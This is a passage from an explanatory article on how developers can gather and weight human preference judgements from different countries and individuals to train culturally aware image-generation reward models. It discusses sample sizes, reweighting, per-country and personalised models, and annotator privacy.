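| Design | Minority members | Standard error, minority | Standard error, whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census-like | 50 | 0.071 | 0.016 |
| Equal-sized groups, then weighted | 500 | 0.022 | 0.021 |

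Using groups of equal size cuts the error for the minority by more than two-thirds but raises the national error by about a third. This is worthwhile for most questions about whose preferences a model misses.

Recruitment seldom goes to plan, however. Zhang and colleagues also built a preference dataset called Community Alignment, for which they wanted annotators who resembled each country's users of generative AI. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. Many people over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. The instructions were in English, so everyone had to know some, and about 82% of the Indian annotators had a degree or similar qualification. The researchers ran a second round of recruitment for the missing groups, then selected a subset balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. They could not balance education, and 74% of the Indian subset are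 still graduates.

### How many people should judge each picture?

If n people in a region judge a pair of images and a share p of the region prefers the first, the standard error of the estimated share is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If people in a region are evenly split between two images, the estimated share preferring one of them has a standard error of about 0.29 with three annotators and about 0.09 with 30. All three annotators will agree a quarter of the time, making the region look unanimous. The difference between two regions is even less certain, because both estimates contain errors. To detect reliably that 60% of one region and 40% of another prefer the same image, researchers would need nearly 100 people in each.

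A design with 10 countries, 1,000 image pairs and three annotators per country for each pair needs 30,000 judgements, or 250 hours of work at 30 seconds each. Zhang and colleagues' annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education, so wages would come to between $7,000 and $22,500. Recruitment, checking and translation would add to that, but many developers could afford the total.

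This design can estimate a country's general leaning, such as how often people there choose the more photorealistic image of a pair. Each country supplies 3,000 judgements, which would give a standard error of 0.9 percentage points if they were all independent. They aren't, because each annotator brings the same taste to every pair. If each person judges m pairs, and two judgements by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the error grows by a factor of

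√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a modest ρ of 0.05, the standard error depends heavily on how many people share the work:

| Annotators per country | Pairs judged by each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 6.5 points |
| 25 | 120 | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 30 | 1.4 points |

Every row has the same number of judgements, so spreading them over more people is the least expensive way to improve the data. *CulturalFrames* used at least 25 annotators per country but collected only three ratings per image.

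The design can also show whether people agree more with their compatriots than with foreigners, which is impossible with one annotator per region. Three annotators per country are too few to establish which image most people there prefer in any particular pair. If 60% of a country prefers one image, the majority of its three annotators will pick the other about 35% of the time. The design also provides little data on narrow subjects. If 20 of the pairs show weddings, each country has only 60 judgements about them.

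The same 30,000 judgements could instead cover 100 pairs with 30 annotators per country. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, tests comparing two AI models could be more reproducible with fewer items and as many as 100 responses to each. The best number also depends on the analysis. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) used safety ratings of chatbot conversations. With a total budget of 1,000 responses, the best number per item was 100 under one method of resampling the ratings and 40 under another.

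Reward models, however, must be trained on many different pictures. A sensible compromise is to collect a few judgements per pair for most of the data, which is used for training, and many per pair for a smaller set, which is used to measure how groups differ.

### Choosing what people compare

Community Alignment follows roughly that plan. The researchers collected it in two rounds in 2025, and it contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people:

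| Country | Language | Annotators | In the balanced subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 672 | 350 |
| France | French | 505 | 225 |
| Italy | Italian | 531 | 290 |
| Brazil | Portuguese | 703 | 575 |
| India | Hindi or English | 1,192 | 775 |

For this text dataset, annotators chose the best of four chatbot answers to prompts they wrote themselves and prompts the researchers supplied, and continued each conversation for two to four turns. They were told to follow their own opinion and ignore what the company might value. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, whereas only one person judged each prompt in PRISM, so researchers can see how opinions on the same answers differ.

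The main innovation is how the researchers produced the answers. Developers usually draw each candidate answer independently from a model, and language models tend to give similar answers to everyday prompts. When Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four this way, on average only 15% of sets included an answer that expressed traditional values, such as religious faith or deference to family, so someone who wanted such an answer usually could not choose one. If every answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, and a developer would need about 23 answers per prompt for 60% of sets to include a traditional one.

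Zhang and colleagues reached 60% with four answers. They asked a model to write all the answers at once and to make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with an answer expressing survival values, which stress economic and physical security, rose from 30% to 53%.

To measure the effect on training, the researchers prepared three versions of the candidate answers to PRISM's prompts. GPT-4o picked the answer in each set that best expressed a given value, and the researchers tuned Llama models on those choices. GPT-4o then compared the tuned model's answers with the original model's. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the tuned model's answer better expressed the value, for the smaller Llama model after direct preference optimisation. A score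 of 50 means no change.

| Target value | Independent answers, one model | Independent answers, 21 models | Deliberately different answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49 | 56 | 81 |
| Secular-rational | 53 | 53 | 70 |
| Survival | 51 | 62 | 81 |
| Self-expression | 68 | 63 | 96 |

Asking one model for deliberately different answers helped much more than using 21 models, and it gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, tuning method and model tested. But the same AI judge supplied the training choices and the final scores, so the experiment shows that varied candidate answers make a preference easier to learn, not that people liked the tuned models better.

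The survey results also suggest some caution about claims that ordinary answers serve people badly. Each participant saw a default answer from Llama and three answers written to express different values. Americans chose the default 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with 25% for random choice. The main analysis left these choices out because the default usually resembled one of the other answers and would have skewed the results. The finding that models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences therefore reflects only the values people chose when they did not pick the default.

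### What an image version would need

An image version would start with prompts that leave details open, such as "a family dinner". If all four pictures generated from the prompt show a European dining table, a person in Accra can only choose which European dinner looks best.

Asking a language model to write four different descriptions of the dinner would help, but it might fill them with clichés, as the prompt rewriters did when they added sombreros to Mexican scenes. People from each country could write or correct the descriptions instead. The image model must also be able to draw what is described. If it draws a bank when asked for banku, people won't have a fair choice about Ghanaian food, so developers might have to use several models or include real photographs.

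The pictures should also be about equally well made, so that annotators don't choose one for its polish. Annotators need a way to reject all four. A short explanation of each choice would show whether they were judging the food or the lighting. In Community Alignment, 44% of the comparisons come with an explanation.

### Keeping the differences in the record

A dataset that stores only the winning image loses information. The researchers who built LIVS, the Montreal dataset, had to merge several criteria into one result for each pair of images. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation that covers the project, recommends documenting how the researchers reduced the judgements to one label. It also treats neutral answers as results in their own right, which might call for more discussion or better criteria. Keeping the original judgements lets others combine them differently later.

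Linking each choice to an annotator's profile, as PRISM does, creates a privacy problem. Four age bands, two genders and four levels of education make 32 combinations. With 25 annotators in a country, many would be the only person with their combination, and a colleague or relative could recognise them. The risk is greater when the conversations are personal. Community Alignment invited annotators to talk about religion, family or politics, but told them not to include names, addresses or other identifying details.

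Researchers can publish broader categories, keep detailed profiles under restricted access and let people decline to answer. Each protection reduces the information available. About 18% of Community Alignment's US annotators preferred not to state their ethnicity, so researchers cannot use their choices to compare ethnic groups.

### Giving some judgements more weight

Reweighting keeps a single reward model but changes how much each group's judgements count. If a group supplies a share s of the data and the developer wants the group to have a share t of the influence, each of its judgements gets a weight of t/s. To give two groups equal influence when one supplied 80% of the judgements, the developer would weight that group's judgements by 0.625 and the other's by 2.5.

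Weights cannot replace missing people. A standard measure of how much information weighted data contains is the effective sample size:

(Σw)² / Σw²

where w is the weight of each judgement. For 1,000 judgements split 80 to 20 per cent, equal influence reduces the effective sample size to 640. If the split is 98 to 2 per cent, it falls to about 78, because 20 judgements now count as much as the other 980. One careless annotator among those 20 could change what the model learns about the whole group. The result is also still a single score per picture, which may suit neither group.

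### A reward model for each country

Separate reward models avoid that compromise, but each has less data to learn from. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to reduce this problem, using text data. It starts from a general reward model and tunes a copy for each of seven countries in PRISM, including Chile, South Africa and Mexico.

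Their method first discards most of the choices that the general model already predicts, since these reveal little that is specific to the country. It then weights the remaining choices by

W = min(exp((r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / β), 1)

where r is the general model's score and β controls how sharply the weights fall. With β at 1, a choice that contradicts the general model by half a point gets a weight of 0.61, and one that contradicts it by two points gets 0.14. Oh and colleagues reason that mild disagreements are more likely to reflect culture and strong ones are more likely to be errors or extreme views.

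On average, the general model predicted 58.6% of people's choices correctly. Ordinary tuning on each country's data raised this to 62.1%, and the new method reached 63.4%. A stronger general model barely improved, from 62.6% before tuning to 62.9% after ordinary tuning and 63.0% with the best version of the new method. Some countries' test groups also had only three or four people, because these countries had little more than 20 participants and the researchers held back about 15% of them for testing.

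The more revealing test used only the choices that contradicted the general model. The best country models predicted only 28.7% of these, so they still matched the general model in most cases where the country's participants disagreed with it. Oh and colleagues consider this a healthy balance, because a model that follows every unusual choice could become biased. But strong disagreements may also be what makes a group distinctive. If people in one country find a picture insulting and everyone else finds it charming, this formula will give that country's judgement almost no weight.

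### An image model for each country

Developers can also adapt the image model itself. Malakouti, Ghadiyaram and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old and fairly small model, separately for 16 countries. They used 100 images per country and one graphics card for each. They call the resulting change in the model's parameters a cultural vector, and they can apply it at any strength:

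θ = θ₀ + ατ

Here θ₀ stands for the original parameters, τ for the country's vector and α for the strength. The model is unchanged when α is 0 and fully fine-tuned when α is 1.

At a strength of 0.7, the average score for cultural faithfulness rose from 3.75 to 4.46 out of 5. Pictures score higher if they fit the country's culture and lower if they exaggerate it or include invented details. For activities that the training images had not covered, the average score rose only from 3.69 to 3.82. GPT-4o gave these scores, and AI judges agree only loosely with people about culture.

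The experiment did not use preference data, because its training images came from commercial image generators. It shows that a small set of pictures can shift a model towards one country. A developer could use pictures chosen by local annotators instead, which would also reduce the risk of stereotyping, since generated images repeat the clichés of the models that made them. At strength settings above 0.7, the pictures also contained more exaggeration and more invented details.

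Merging causes problems for image models, as it does for rewards. When Malakouti and colleagues averaged the vectors of several countries, the images of each country became less faithful as more countries were added. They also tested whether a country without training images could use the vectors of the other 15. A standard merging method scored 3.43, lower than the untuned model. Giving more weight to countries with similar customs, as judged from a language model's descriptions, raised the score to 3.82.

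People from 11 countries ranked the pictures from these versions. The similarity-weighted version had an average rank of 1.72, compared with 2.08 for the untuned model and 2.20 for plain merging, and came first in 10 of the countries. These rankings are stronger evidence than the AI scores, and the method offers some help to countries for which nobody has collected data. It still treats each country as one culture, as Malakouti and colleagues acknowledge.

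### Adapting to one person

A single reward model can serve many people if it takes information about the person as an input. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) trained one on about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images generated by recent models, with 15 people rating each image. The reward model receives the image, the prompt, the user's background (including age and gender) and a learned profile of the user's taste. For a new user, it builds a profile from 15 ratings by finding existing users with similar taste.

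The researchers then used the reward model to improve pictures without retraining the image model. A language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, FLUX.2 drew them, and the variation with the highest-scoring picture became the starting point for the next round. Participants compared the results in 7,650 pairs, without knowing how each picture had been made. The scores below use the same kind of scale as Arena's ratings:

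| Pictures improved for | Score |
|---|---|
| The participant's own taste | 1065 |
| Another participant's taste | 1038 |
| Nobody (original prompt) | 1016 |
| HPSv3, a general reward model | 959 |
| Q-Align, a general quality scorer | 922 |

The general scorers made pictures worse than leaving the prompt alone, often by oversaturating them. Personalisation helped only slightly. On this scale, a picture made for the participant's own taste would beat one made for someone else's about 54% of the time and the original about 57%. Nearly half of the improvement over the original also appeared when the picture was made for another person. The study covered only 18 prompts and the tastes of six users, all of whom had supplied training data.

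Predicting disagreements was harder still. When two people preferred different images from the same pair, the reward model was right 61.4% of the time for users in its training data and 55.2% for new users, compared with 50% for guessing.

Maerten and colleagues also generated pictures for the average member of different age groups, and those for younger people were more saturated. Using an age group's average profile only until a user has made some choices would do less harm than using it permanently.

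*Personalize at Test Time* keeps the personal part much smaller. Its reward model scores every image on 50 shared visual dimensions, and each user has only a list of weights for them:

λ(user) = G + b(user)

G contains the shared weights, and b contains the user's differences from them. Training penalises large differences, so the weights for a user with few recorded choices stay close to the average. For Pick-a-Pic users with 31 to 60 training comparisons, personal weights correctly predicted 77.1% of new choices, compared with 69.3% for a single shared set. In a test of image generation, the personalised pictures won 63.0% of comparisons with the ordinary generator's.

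Fifty numbers describing a user's taste are easier to protect than a full history of their prompts and pictures, and an app could store them on the user's device. Companies may prefer to keep the numbers, because information about taste is commercially valuable. *Sell It Before You Make It* (2025) describes an Alibaba service that generates personalised pictures of products that don't exist yet.

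### When a group disagrees with itself

A developer could add a country term to the same formula, between the shared weights and the personal ones. How far it should move the prediction depends on how much countries really differ and how many people answered. Under a simple statistical model, the best estimate moves from the overall average towards the country's observed result by a fraction

s² / (s² + p(1 − p)/n)

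where s is the typical difference between a country's true share and the overall average. If s is 0.1 and opinion is close to an even split, the fraction is about 0.11 with three annotators and 0.55 with 30. Suppose 50% of people overall prefer a picture, and all three annotators in Ghana do. The estimate for Ghana should then be about 55%, not 100%.

For many subjects s may be close to zero. On the everyday prompts in their survey, Zhang and colleagues found that preferences in the five countries looked much alike, although they varied widely within each country. A separate reward model for each country would cost five times as much to maintain and would hardly improve predictions of anyone's choices. Personal weights or a varied set of pictures would be more useful. Before training, the developer can check whether knowing an annotator's country improves predictions for people whose choices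 the model has not seen.

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) tested personal models, which predict individual annotators' labels, on English-language datasets. The models made larger errors for people who often disagreed with the other annotators, while having few labels from a person made no significant difference. Personal models may therefore work least well for the same people whom an average serves worst. A single accuracy figure for all users would hide this, so developers should report accuracy separately for the people who disagree most with the majority.
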